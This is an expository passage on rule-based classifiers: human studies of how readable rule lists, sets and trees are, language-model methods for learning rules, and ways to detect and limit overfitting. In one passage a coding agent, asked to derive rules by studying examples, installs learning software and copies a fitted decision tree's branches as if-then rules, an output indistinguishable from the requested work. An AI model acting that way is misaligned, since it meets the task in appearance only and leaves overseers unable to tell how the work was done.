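In the 2019 experiment, none of these changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the 2018 experiment, accuracy fell slightly as the rule sets got longer, but the drop was statistically significant only in the medical version. In that version, accuracy rose with the number of new concepts, perhaps because harder material made people concentrate.

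These results do not establish that people follow ten lines as reliably as two, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no deadline. Any difficulty therefore showed up mainly as extra time. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same work, describes pilot studies in which time limits made accuracy much lower, and people preferred to guess rather than let the time run out. Both teams also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which in 2019 removed more than half of the recruits, so those who remained were already fairly good at reading rules.

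At one second a line, ten extra lines in a rule set would add about 80 minutes a day for a clerk with 500 messages, even if every answer was right. At the 2018 rate, they would add nearly five hours. A clerk who doesn't have that time will start to skim and make mistakes.

The kind of question affected accuracy more than the size of the set did. In the 2019 experiment on size, the odds of a right answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of those for a simulation question in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the food version. Counterfactual answers also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the marking, which accepted any valid combination of foods or medicines as a right answer to a simulation question. But of the three kinds of question, counterfactual ones are the closest to editing rules, because an editor has to foresee which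 answers will change, and someone who classifies every message correctly may still be bad at that.

### Lists, sets, tables and trees

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared decision sets with rule lists by giving 47 students on a data-mining course either a decision set of 12 rules or a rule list of 11, both learned from the same medical records. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. Those with the decision set got 97 percent right and took 28 seconds per question, compared with 82 percent and 36 seconds for those with the rule list.

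The gap was much wider when students had to describe in writing all the patients to whom the rules assigned a certain disease. With the decision set, 81 percent of the descriptions were correct, against 17 percent with the list. Correct descriptions took just under two minutes with the set and more than six and a half with the list. A common mistake was to forget that a rule in a list applies only if none of the earlier ones do.

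This is strong evidence that ordering the rules makes a class hard to describe, but it doesn't show which form a shop should use. Different algorithms produced the two models, and the list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. The marking also favoured decision sets. Students had to explain every rule for the disease, but the marking guideline in the paper doesn't mention conflicts between rules. In the researchers' data, a tie-break or the default decided 14 to 22 percent of cases. Nobody had to classify a fully described patient, the task that suits a list best because the reader can stop at the first match.

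Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, asked people to classify cases, judge whether a statement agreed with a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The participants were business students who had never used any of the types of model being tested. They did best with decision tables, which lay out combinations of conditions so that every case matches exactly one entry. With larger models, the students answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently, though this pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Size can therefore reduce accuracy, even if an experiment like Lage and colleagues' shows no visible effect. Size is also a problem for decision tables, because ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and a table stays small only if most of them can share entries.

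Putting each feature in its own column gives some of the advantage of a table without changing the rules. Yuan and colleagues showed 18 rules to 338 people, either in this layout or as ordinary text. When people had to find the rules that matched a few facts and name their most common prediction, the columns cut the average time from over 40 seconds to under 30. Accuracy was close to 100 percent either way. Replacing words with small graphics made little further difference on this task. But the 18 rules used only eight features. If each of the shop's rules tests something different, most of the cells will be empty.

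For trees, the length of the path a reader follows matters more than the size of the tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 endings. They varied the number of endings, the number of branches at each split, and the depth of the deepest ending that readers had to reach to answer. That depth mattered most. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work that one prediction takes. A large tree can be quick to use if common cases end near the top. The same may be true of a long list that settles most messages in its first few lines, but Piltaver and colleagues tested only trees.

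### Easy to follow and convincing

In some studies people have preferred the larger model. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The students favoured larger models for a dataset on labour contracts, which they probably knew something about, and smaller models for one on contact lenses. Piltaver and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that complexity makes a model harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cited it as evidence that a larger model can be easier to interpret. In an older study, medical experts rejected learned rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute.

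Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argue that such results look contradictory because researchers confuse comprehensibility with plausibility. They call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule set that labels every message ordinary could not be easier to apply, but someone who has just had an electric shock would not accept it.

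In a series of experiments on plausibility, 390 participants compared pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. For example, the short rule might call a mushroom edible because it smells of anise, and the long one because of its gills, stalk, ring and spores. Participants rated the longer rules as more plausible for mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, but length made no clear difference for films or traffic accidents. They did not prefer the shorter rules on any subject.

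Part of this preference came from misreading the word "and". In logic, adding a condition with "and" never increases the number of matching cases. In everyday English, "we invited friends and colleagues" covers people who are only one or the other. The researchers repeated the test with an entry quiz that checked whether people understood "and" as an intersection. The share who failed the quiz rose from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms and from 11 to 31 percent for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms.

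For people who write rules in plain language, the failure rates may matter more than the preferences. The word "and" can include two groups, as in "Business customers and customers with three complaints are urgent", or only their overlap, as in "if the sender is a business customer and has complained three times". A program always applies "and" in code the same way, but a person reading the code can still misunderstand it.

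When Fürnkranz and colleagues printed each rule's precision and coverage beside it, people also found film rules more plausible if their precision was higher, but not if their coverage was. One pair had a rule that was correct for 52 percent of 995 films and a longer rule that was correct for 53 percent of 55 films. With so few films, the extra percentage point means almost nothing. Adding conditions to a rule usually raises its precision and lowers its coverage, so readers who judge rules by precision and not coverage will tend to approve the ones that overfit.

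These experiments tested single rules that nobody had to apply, so they don't show that people like long rule sets, let alone that they can use them. But they do show why a shop shouldn't rely on asking its staff whether the rules seem clear. People may approve of a rule with four sensible-sounding conditions and still apply it wrongly. Ratings that people give straight after using the rules are more informative. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, these ratings broadly followed the time taken, although the researchers warn that people on Mechanical Turk may rate quick tasks more favourably because finishing quickly earns them more per hour.

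### How many rules are too many

Most of these experiments used far fewer rules than the shop's 200. Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues used at most 10 lines, Piltaver and colleagues used decision trees with up to 11 leaves, Lakkaraju and colleagues used up to 12 rules, and Yuan and colleagues used up to 18. This range covers the typical rule sets that a language model wrote in Kumar and colleagues' study, but not the decision sets that Siala and colleagues checked for conflicts, which averaged 175 rules. Two older learning methods also exceeded the range, producing 32 and 38 rules on the medical records that Lakkaraju and colleagues used.

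If each line kept adding between 1 and 4 seconds, answering a question would take roughly 3 to 13 minutes longer with a 200-line set than with a two-line set. There is no good reason to expect the increase to stay linear up to that length, since readers might learn to jump to the relevant part, or they might give up and guess.

Little evidence supports the limits people propose for the size of a rule set. The old figure of about seven items describes what a person can hold in mind at once, but someone reading from a list doesn't have to remember it. Yuan and colleagues remark that lists of more than about ten rules can become "surprisingly daunting to interpret", but they didn't test that number, and their participants were nearly always right with 18. They chose 18 because a pilot study suggested that it was neither too simple nor too complex. Huysmans and colleagues proposed that a model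 is of little practical use beyond some level of complexity. That is plausible, but the level must depend on whether readers have to classify one case or describe a whole class, and on how much time they have.

A shop would do better to measure its own limit by testing people on its real list, with the time they would have at work and with messages that reach the late rules, the exceptions and the default. The test needs many answers, since 30 right answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of almost 10 percent.

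None of these teams tested a rule set that people had revised repeatedly or one that a language model had written. The alien experiments used a new alien for every question, so participants couldn't get used to a set of rules. Support staff do get used to theirs, which makes them faster until someone changes a line. To test how such a change affects them, a shop could let one group use a list for a few weeks, add an exception, and then give the group messages that the exception affects. A second group would classify the same messages after seeing only the revised list. If the experienced group made more mistakes, the cause would be their memory of the old rules, since both groups would be reading the same list.

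## Learning rules from examples

The shop's staff wrote their rules by hand. If they have a few hundred old messages marked "urgent" or "ordinary", they could instead use a program that learns rules from them. Most such programs build the set one rule at a time:

1. Propose a rule, such as "if the message contains 'charged' and 'twice', it is urgent".
2. Count how many messages it matches and how many of those are urgent, which gives its coverage and precision.
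3. Keep the rule if the counts are good enough, and otherwise drop it.
4. Turn to the messages that the set still gets wrong, and start again.

A conventional learner builds rules from a fixed set of conditions. For a table of customers, these might be "age over 40" or "pays monthly"; for messages, they might be whether a certain word occurs. The program tries each condition, keeps the one that most improves the rule's counts of correct and incorrect matches, and adds further conditions in the same way. It may then prune the rule by deleting conditions that fit only chance patterns in the examples. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) presented RIPPER, a fast learner of this type that can handle hundreds of thousands of examples.

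A search can use only the conditions on its list, and it selects them using only their counts. If one training message mentions an electric shock and none mentions sparks, the search has no basis for putting "sparks" in a rule. A language model can propose a rule that covers both, because it has learned from other text that they are related.

### How CLIPPER builds a rule set

Kumar and colleagues' CLIPPER keeps the loop of an older learner, SLIPPER, and replaces only the search. Cohen and Singer introduced SLIPPER in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (1999). It uses boosting, which gives every training example a weight and changes the weights after each new rule, so that the examples the set still gets wrong count more when SLIPPER learns the next one. This produces a weighted rule set in which the default has points too.

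Every rule in a CLIPPER set argues for the same class, normally the rarer one, and the default supplies the case for the other. Each round goes like this:

1. The program draws up to 100 training examples, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn.
2. It gives them to a language model, with their classes and column names, and requests one rule in the form of a short Python function.
3. It runs the rule on all the training examples. It adds up the weight of the matches that belong to the rule's class, *p*, and the weight of the other matches, *q*.
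4. It keeps the rule if √*p* − √*q* is larger than the same difference for a rule that matches everything, whichever class that rule predicts. Otherwise it adjusts the default's points and reweights all the examples to suit.
5. If it keeps the rule, it calculates the rule's points, *α*, and reweights the examples that the rule matches.

The formulas for the last step are:

*α* = ½ ln((*p* + *ε*) / (*q* + *ε*))

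new weight = old weight × e<sup>−*yα*</sup>

Here *y* is 1 for an example of the rule's class and −1 for any other example. The number *ε* is 1 divided by twice the number of training examples, and it prevents division by zero. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose half of the shop's 200 marked messages are urgent, so that each message starts with a weight of 0.005. A rule matches 20 messages, 17 of them urgent. Then *p* is 0.085, *q* is 0.015 and *ε* is 0.0025, which gives the rule about 0.8 points. The weights of the 17 urgent messages shrink to 45 percent of their earlier values, and those of the 3 ordinary messages more than double. The rule's correct matches outweighed its mistakes by almost six to one before this step, but now the two are nearly equal, so proposing the same rule again would gain almost nothing.

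The same thing happened when CLIPPER learned to predict which people earn more than $50,000 a year. In the first round, the model tested the conditions "married, has at least a bachelor's degree and works at least 40 hours a week". The high earners who met these conditions had a total weight of 0.141, and the other people who met them had a total weight of 0.021. After the program had kept two rules, the totals were 0.045 and 0.057. The model then proposed a rule about married managers, which failed the test in step 4.

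### A language model against a search

Kumar and colleagues compared the two on eight tabular datasets, on topics such as income, loan repayment, strokes and reoffending. For each training set size, they drew ten random samples, or seeds, and averaged the results. CLIPPER used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that cost about four cents per run. The table gives the average error, in percent, on held-out cases from the seven datasets that were large enough for every training set size. In these runs, the model could also check a condition's weights on the full training set before settling on a rule.

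| Method | 100 examples | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one rule at a time, reweighting examples | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Model, one rule at a time, removing covered examples | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Model, whole set at once | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| Search of all the training data, reweighting examples | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

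With up to 250 examples, the model did better than the search, and the search did better with 600 or more. One reason is that the model was given only 100 examples per round. When the search had the same limit, the model had the lower error at all nine sizes that Kumar and colleagues tried. But on a separate group of datasets, the model's error rose slightly with samples of 200 or 400 examples, and it made counting mistakes on long samples.

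Giving the model the results of a search helped more. In one version of CLIPPER, the prompt included the best single condition for each column, with its weights on the full training set. That version had a lower error than the full search at every size except 2,000, where its error was 21.6 percent and the full search's was 21.3 percent.

Writing the whole set at once was clearly worse than writing one rule at a time, by 2.4 points at 1,200 examples. But the two methods differed in more than the order of work. When writing the whole set at once, the model had far fewer attempts, and the program accepted or rejected the set as a unit, so a failed set left only the default. The first two rows differ by at most 0.4 points, so it hardly mattered whether the program reweighted the covered examples or removed them.

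To test how much the model relied on prior knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, columns, categories and classes with meaningless labels. With 250 examples, average error across all eight datasets rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. The full search had an error of 23.1 percent on the same data, so the model was more accurate than the search only when it had the real names. The effect varied by dataset, with error rising by 3.3 points for drinking water safety but falling by 2.2 points for college attendance. These datasets are also well known, and their names might help a model recall the data as well as reason about it.

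The model's lead was much larger on text. On five collections of spam and reviews, with 750 training texts, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8 percent and SLIPPER's was 26.0. SLIPPER did strangely badly on YouTube spam, where its error rose as it got more examples, but the gap is still more than 7 points without that collection. Most of the lead remained when the model could test only whether words occurred, as SLIPPER does, with an error of 16.4 percent. Memory can't explain all of the lead, because CLIPPER also did better on economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training had ended. Its error there was 6.9 percent, and SLIPPER's was 8.4.

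With enough examples, search can catch up on text too. In another test, the rules had to pick which of 55 medical calculators to use, based on a patient's notes. With 220 notes, CLIPPER was right 23.9 percent of the time and search 18.6 percent. With about 3,300 notes, search was right more often, at 30.9 percent compared with 28.5 percent for CLIPPER.

A language model is therefore the better choice when examples are few and the columns have meaningful names, or when the cases are texts. Search is better for a large table, especially one with coded columns. Its results are also easier to reproduce, since a language model can write different rules from the same data. A team with a moderately large table can combine the two, as the version with search results did.

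That combination tends to produce more rules. With 2,000 examples, the version with search results averaged 16 rules, while SLIPPER averaged 9. A version that could also request new search results as it worked produced sets of 1 to 74 rules. CLIPPER's medians of 4.5 to 13.5 rules therefore don't guarantee that the next set will be short.

Readers can't tell from the finished rules which method produced them. Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents, programs in which a language model can write and run its own code, and wanted them to write rules by studying the examples. One agent, Sol, installed existing learning software in 10 of its 24 runs. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree to loan data and copied the branches as if-then statements. The instructions had not forbidden this, and the result looked like any other readable classifier. When the researchers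 prohibited this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent.

### Drafting a set and then repairing it

In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model drafts a set of rules and then repairs it, as in the medical method of Xu and colleagues. The model first writes rules for each class, usually as text patterns. A program tests them on examples it has set aside, groups the mistakes by type and shows the model some of each type. The model can then change, add or delete rules. The program accepts a revision if the overall score on the set-aside examples does not fall, or if precision rises.

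RuleChef's instructions to the model favour precision, on the grounds that a missed case is easier to fix later than a wrong match. A case that no rule matches gets no class, although the system can pass it to a language model. In a test with 200 questions from bank customers, RuleChef's 126 rules matched 62.5 percent of the questions and classified 97.6 percent of those correctly.

Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef and CLIPPER with the same language model on five kinds of questions from the same collection. CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs. With 200 training questions, its error was 8.0 percent and RuleChef's was 39.7 percent, even though questions that matched no rule were assigned the most common class. Kumar and colleagues report that after the first repairs, RuleChef usually replaced its initial rules with one broad pattern per class, and its rules matched only about half of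 the questions.

Kovács and colleagues report no such collapse on the bank questions, and 126 rules for five classes would be about 25 per class. However, their rule sets did shrink on another task, finding personal details in court decisions, where they also used the model to steer the repairs and merge overlapping rules. The method produced 36 rules without this step, 21 after three rounds of it and 9 after eight. The 9 rules scored about as well as the 36, given that repeated runs can differ by around three points.

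The collapse may therefore depend on the language model, since Kovács and colleagues used Kimi K2 and Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The large gap in error does not depend on the model, because RuleChef's error was 39 percent even in its developers' own test if unmatched questions count as mistakes. Counting them as mistakes is harsh for a system that is meant to leave hard cases to something else. A shop that can pass unmatched messages to a clerk might be satisfied with rules that are nearly always right about the rest.

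Replacing 25 patterns with one doesn't necessarily make a rule set easier to read, because a single pattern can join thirty phrases with "or", and anyone checking it has to read all thirty.

Repairs can also make a rule set much larger. *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* describes an experiment by mySociety, a British charity, to sort parliamentary motions by subject. A language model wrote a new pattern for every missing label and narrowed the patterns behind every wrong one. The process was meant to continue until the rules made no mistakes on 1,000 training motions, but at first it got stuck because the model kept writing patterns that were too general and then trying to narrow them. After the team cut the categories to eight, the process finished with 1,500 patterns, more than one per training motion.

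On another 1,000 motions, the patterns assigned 230 correct labels and 41 wrong ones, and missed 73. Their precision was 85 percent, and they found 76 percent of the correct labels. Anyone can look up which pattern produced a label, but few people will read all 1,500 patterns. mySociety concludes that the method suits small, precise categories where there is good reason to expect keywords to work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the hacking investigation mentioned earlier, also used patterns built with AI help to classify agents' messages.

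### Learning rules in plain language

The rules described so far in this section are code, but EXTC, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, learns a decision set in plain language. A language model then applies each rule to each text. They tested EXTC on three tasks: judging whether a contract supports a statement, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper from its reviews, and predicting whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

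EXTC starts with no rules and goes through the training texts in batches of 30. If a rule matches a text but assigns the wrong class, the model identifies the cause and rewrites the rule with exceptions. If no rule matches and the default class is wrong, the model looks for what the missed texts have in common and writes new rules for them.

Every version of every rule goes into a pool, and after each batch the program selects up to eight rules from it. It looks for the set that does best on 400 validation cases, with a small penalty for each rule. The language model applies each rule to each case separately, and the program stores the answers. With 40 candidate rules, this takes 16,000 model calls. The program can then score any of the roughly 77 million possible sets of eight by combining stored answers. If the model read all the rules together, every new combination would need a new set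 of calls. The program builds up the most promising sets by adding one rule at a time, without trying every set.

The final sets contained five rules for contracts, two for paper reviews and four for hospital patients. The first hospital rule predicts that a patient will return if the patient goes home with serious, ongoing cancer or transplant disease. Signs of this include cancer that is spreading, recent chemotherapy, and symptoms that still need close follow-up. Its five exceptions are, in shortened form:

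- The patient has a history of cancer or a transplant, but the disease is stable and there is no acute complication.
- The main problem is something else, such as a fall or a skin infection, and the patient is stable or improving.
- The transplant was long ago, and any mild kidney trouble needs no further hospital tests.
- The patient is improving and needs only routine checks or a short course of antibiotics.
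- The patient is tolerating planned treatment, and the disease is not getting worse.

Each exception makes sense, but a reader has to weigh "recent chemotherapy" in the rule against "tolerating planned treatment" in the last exception. The third exception closely resembles one of the rule's example patients, so it may have been added because of that one patient. A set of four rules like this one is also much longer than a reader might expect from the number of rules.

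Rule names can also mislead readers who only skim them. One of the two rules for paper reviews predicts rejection, but it is named "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", which sounds like a reason to accept a paper. The name describes the rule's exceptions.

### What the small classifier does with the rulebook

EXTC learns the rulebook in its first stage. In the second, a large model reads the rulebook, classifies the training texts and explains its answers. Zhou and colleagues then train a much smaller model to imitate the explanations that led to correct answers. In the third, the small model tries each text several times and receives a reward for correct answers. This stage concentrates on texts that the small model classifies correctly only some of the time, including many that the large model got wrong even with the rulebook.

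The table shows F1 scores on held-out cases, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 1. For each class, F1 combines precision with recall, the share of that class's cases that the classifier finds.

| Classifier | Contracts | Paper reviews | Hospital returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model without rules | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Stage 1: large model applies the rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
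| Stage 2: small model imitates explanations | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Stage 3: small model learns from rewards | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Small model trained only on the correct classes | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

The rulebook helped the large model on contracts and hospital returns, but its gain on paper reviews was too small to distinguish from chance. The classifier in the last row never had any rules, yet it comes close to the full system on hospital returns and matches or nearly matches it on the other two tasks. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the later stages without the rulebook, the final score fell by less than 0.01 on contracts and paper reviews and by 0.045 on hospital returns. Most of the accuracy on contracts and paper reviews therefore does not depend on learned rules.

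The final small model takes little compute to run, but it classifies texts without seeing the rulebook. The large model's instructions also barred it from naming rules in its explanations, so the small model learned from explanations that cite none. A doctor who reads the small model's reasons for a prediction therefore cannot look up which rule it followed, if any.

Zhou and colleagues call the rulebook a global explanation of what the system has learned. The final small model gives the same answer as the rulebook in 85 to 90 percent of held-out cases, depending on the task. Its training was meant to take it beyond the rules, and when the two differ and one is right, the small model is right about twice as often as the rulebook. But the rulebook misdescribes the classifier in the 10 to 15 percent of cases where they differ, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.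 Even when they give the same answer, they may do so for different reasons, since any two fairly accurate classifiers will agree on most cases.

The researchers also tried to turn what the small model had learned back into rules. They collected its correct explanations for hard cases, grouped them by type of reasoning, and had a language model write a rule for each group. On hard held-out cases, the new rules did better than a large model with no rules. For hospital patients, though, the rules correctly classified on average only 50.5 percent of each class, about the same as a coin toss.

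A hospital that wanted its written rules to decide every case would have to stop after the first stage. Based on the table, its F1 would then be 0.055 lower than the finished system's, and it would still need a language model to judge whether each rule applies.

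## How overfitting shows in rules and how to limit it

The exception for old transplants in Zhou and colleagues' hospital rulebook may fit only one patient in the training data. If so, it will be useless for new patients or will misclassify some of them.

The direct measure of overfitting is the error rate on new cases minus the error rate on the cases the rule writer studied. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes overfitting in language-model prompts this way, and warns that a score from a few examples can be a poor estimate of the true error.

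### Signs in the text and in the scores

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule matches only a handful of cases | The event is rare but real, like an electric shock | Find and label more cases that the rule matches |
| A threshold is oddly exact, such as "over £47.32" | A law, contract or price list sets the number | Move the threshold a little and compare results on new cases |
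| An exception describes one remembered case | The case belongs to a known type | Look for other cases that fit the exception |
| Training accuracy rises while accuracy on other cases stalls | There are too few other cases to show a small gain | Use more cases |

Learning programs often produce exact thresholds. Suppose the most expensive ordinary order in the training messages cost £47.04 and the cheapest urgent one cost £47.60. A program may put the threshold halfway between them, at £47.32, though any number in the gap would fit equally well. If £45 and £50 give much the same results on new messages, the shop can use a round number. If the rule works only at £47.32, it probably fits an accident of the training data. A threshold of £135 might look just as arbitrary but come from a customs law, which the staff can look up.

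Low coverage alone isn't a good reason to delete a rule. If a rule matches 5 messages in 1,000, the staff would have to label about 10,000 random messages to see it match 50 times. It is much quicker to run the rule on the archive of unlabelled messages and label only the first 50 matches. This measures the rule's precision, though it can't reveal hazards that the rule misses.

The first three signs are only reasons to suspect overfitting, whereas a growing gap between training accuracy and accuracy on other cases is evidence of it. The staff should watch for this gap using the validation cases, not the held-out cases.

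### How many good-looking rules chance produces

Suppose 30 percent of the shop's 1,000 training messages are urgent. A program tries 10,000 candidate conditions, such as words and phrases, and each matches five messages. If none of them has anything to do with urgency, the chance that a given condition matches five urgent messages is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.0024. The expected number of perfect-looking rules is:

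10,000 × 0.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 24

Suppose a rule learner tests 10,000 conditions that are unrelated to the class it is predicting. Each condition matches five training messages, and 30 percent of all messages belong to that class. By chance, about 24 conditions would be right about all five messages, and about 280 more would be right about four. Someone who reads one of the 24 as a rule sees its 100 percent precision but not the thousands of conditions that failed. On new messages, these rules would be right only about 30 percent of the time. If each matched five new messages, there would be a 6 percent chance that any of the 24 was right about all five.

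Higher coverage makes such luck much rarer. If each of the 10,000 conditions matched eleven messages, chance would produce only about 0.02 perfect-looking rules.

A rule's perfect record is stronger evidence of its precision if somebody settled on the rule before seeing the cases. For a rule that gets *n* out of *n* cases right, the usual one-sided 95 percent lower bound on true precision is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, the precision at which a perfect record would happen only 5 percent of the time. That bound is about 55 percent for five cases and about 94 percent for fifty.

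People also search for conditions, without counting how many they try. A colleague who wants to exclude one misclassified message may think of a dozen wordings and write down the one that works. Because the exception was chosen to fit that message, the message is no evidence for the exception, and the staff should count only the other messages that the exception classifies correctly.

### Growing a rule and cutting it back

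Cohen's RIPPER, the fast rule learner from 1995, uses different examples to write a rule and to shorten it. It puts two-thirds of the examples that no earlier rule covers into a growing set and the rest into a pruning set. It adds conditions until the rule makes no mistakes on the growing set, which often means that the rule overfits. It then tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule and keeps the version with the highest value of this formula on the pruning set:

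(*p* − *n*) / (*p* + *n*)

Here *p* is the number of matching cases that belong to the rule's class, and *n* is the number of other matching cases. Suppose the program has grown the rule "if the message contains 'charged', 'twice' and 'Tuesday', it is urgent". In the pruning set, the rule matches three messages, two of them urgent, so its value is 0.33. Without "Tuesday", it matches 20 messages, 17 of them urgent, and its value rises to 0.7, so RIPPER deletes "Tuesday".

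An earlier method in effect scored each rule by *p* − *n*, its right matches minus its wrong ones. Cohen objected that this prefers a rule with 2,000 right and 1,000 wrong matches to one with 1,000 right and one wrong. But RIPPER's newer formula depends only on precision, so a rule that matches one pruning case and gets it right receives the top score of 1. RIPPER therefore needs another test to decide when to stop adding rules.

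### Charging for each rule

That test uses minimum description length. Imagine two people who both have the shop's 1,000 training messages, but only one of them knows the classes. The first can send the second a set of rules, followed by a list of the messages that the rules get wrong. The best rule set is the one that makes the total shortest:

total length = bits for the rules + bits for the list of errors

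Picking out one of 10,000 conditions takes log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Listing the errors takes log<sub>2</sub> of the number of ways to choose that many messages from 1,000. A rule set with only a default of "ordinary" gets all 300 urgent messages wrong. A rule that corrects five of them shortens the list of errors by about 6 bits, less than the 13.3 bits needed to specify its condition, so all 24 lucky rules fail this test. A one-condition rule would have to correct at least eleven messages to pass.

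The requirement is lower when errors are rare. If 20 errors remain, a new rule needs to correct only three, because a rule would seldom pick out three errors in a row by chance when 98 percent of messages are already right.

RIPPER uses a more elaborate encoding than this one. It stops adding rules when the total length is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far, then deletes rules if that shortens the total. The method suits rules written in code, where a program can list the possible conditions. It is harder to decide how many bits to assign to a plain-language condition such as "the patient is stable".

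CORELS, which found the three-rule rival to COMPAS, has a simpler charge. As Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, explain, it looks for the rule list with the lowest value of:

*R* = share of training cases misclassified + *λK*

*K* is the number of rules, not counting the default, and *λ* is the penalty for each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, each rule adds the same penalty as misclassifying 1 percent of the training cases, so with 1,000 cases, a new rule has to remove at least ten errors to offset its penalty. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in the best list must also classify at least a share *λ* of the cases, which here means ten. The best list can't have more than 1/(2*λ*) = 50 rules, because the default alone can classify half of the cases correctly.

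CORELS builds lists from the top. Later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so those mistakes and the penalties for the rules so far set a minimum *R* for every list that starts the same way. Suppose the first two rules misclassify 60 of 1,000 cases. Any list that begins with them has an *R* of at least 0.06 for the mistakes plus 0.02 for the two rules, or 0.08. If CORELS has already found a complete list with an *R* of 0.075, it can skip them all. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower *R* on the training cases, but another list may still do better on new cases.

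A fixed penalty per rule is the same for a rule with six conditions as for a rule with one, so complexity can build up inside the rules. With the same *λ* and 100,000 messages, each rule would have to remove 1,000 errors, so the shop would lose a correct hazard rule that matched only 300 messages. The formula also gives all errors the same weight, although missing a report of an electric shock is far worse than rushing a reply about a parcel. Angelino and colleagues note that the two classes could have different weights, but they leave that extension to others.

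### Using the same validation cases repeatedly

These methods limit overfitting while a program learns the rules. People may then revise them for years, checking each edit against the same validation cases.

Suppose the shop has 200 validation messages and considers 20 edits. Each edit changes the class of four messages, a different four each time, and each change is as likely to break a message as to fix it, so the edits are worthless. The staff accept an edit if it fixes more messages than it breaks, which happens with probability 5/16. On average they accept about six edits, and the set gets 15 more validation messages right, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. The set is no better than before on new messages, because the staff chose edits that did well on the validation messages by chance.

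The best recent measurements of overfitting come from prompts, which often contain rules in plain language. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds and chose the version with the best validation score. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, average accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation cases but 5.2 points on test cases, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to new cases.

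One task was to decide whether evidence counts as hearsay under American law. For one model, the new prompt raised validation accuracy by 12 points but lowered test accuracy by 2. The validation set had only 25 cases, so the gain was just three more right answers. On the 49 test cases, the prompt corrected eight wrong answers but made nine right ones wrong. With such small sets, the results can also go the other way. On a collection of multiple-choice questions, the other model lost 0.7 points on validation and gained 2.3 on the test.

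Mitra and Mahmud also measured accuracy when the test cases themselves guided the revisions. It was 95.3 percent on those cases, compared with 73.4 percent when the program that rewrote the prompt didn't have access to them.

Small validation sets can make a better version and a worse one look equal. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two sets of prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Both got 16 of 24 development cases right, but one got ten more right than the other on 120 held-out cases.

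*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse failure. GEPA, a method in which a language model reflects on mistakes and rewrites the prompt, used 30 training examples and produced prompts that scored 34.0 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for the original. The test had only 50 questions, worth two points each, but its small size can't plausibly explain a 28-point drop. Useless edits would have left the score about the same, so the new instructions probably did harm.

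*TextReg* (2026) reports that overfitting often comes with longer prompts and a build-up of narrow instructions that suit particular examples. It adds that an overfitted prompt may still do well on held-out cases from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones. If all the shop's labelled messages came from a month when it was selling one faulty kettle, messages from a later month would be a better test than a random share of the same ones.

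Labelling new cases is the most direct way to avoid overfitting to a reused validation set. If the staff label 50 new messages each month and use them to judge that month's edits, chance patterns in the older messages can't affect the decision. The older messages are still useful as regression tests, which the staff rerun after each revision to catch new errors.

If labels are expensive, the team can limit what the rule writer learns from the validation cases. Suppose the writer never sees these cases and finds out only whether each edit passed. After *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> rule sets that the writer could have ended up with. If *H* is the number of possible rule sets and *n* is the number of validation cases, one can be 95 percent sure that the true error is above the validation error by no more than:

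√((ln *H* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

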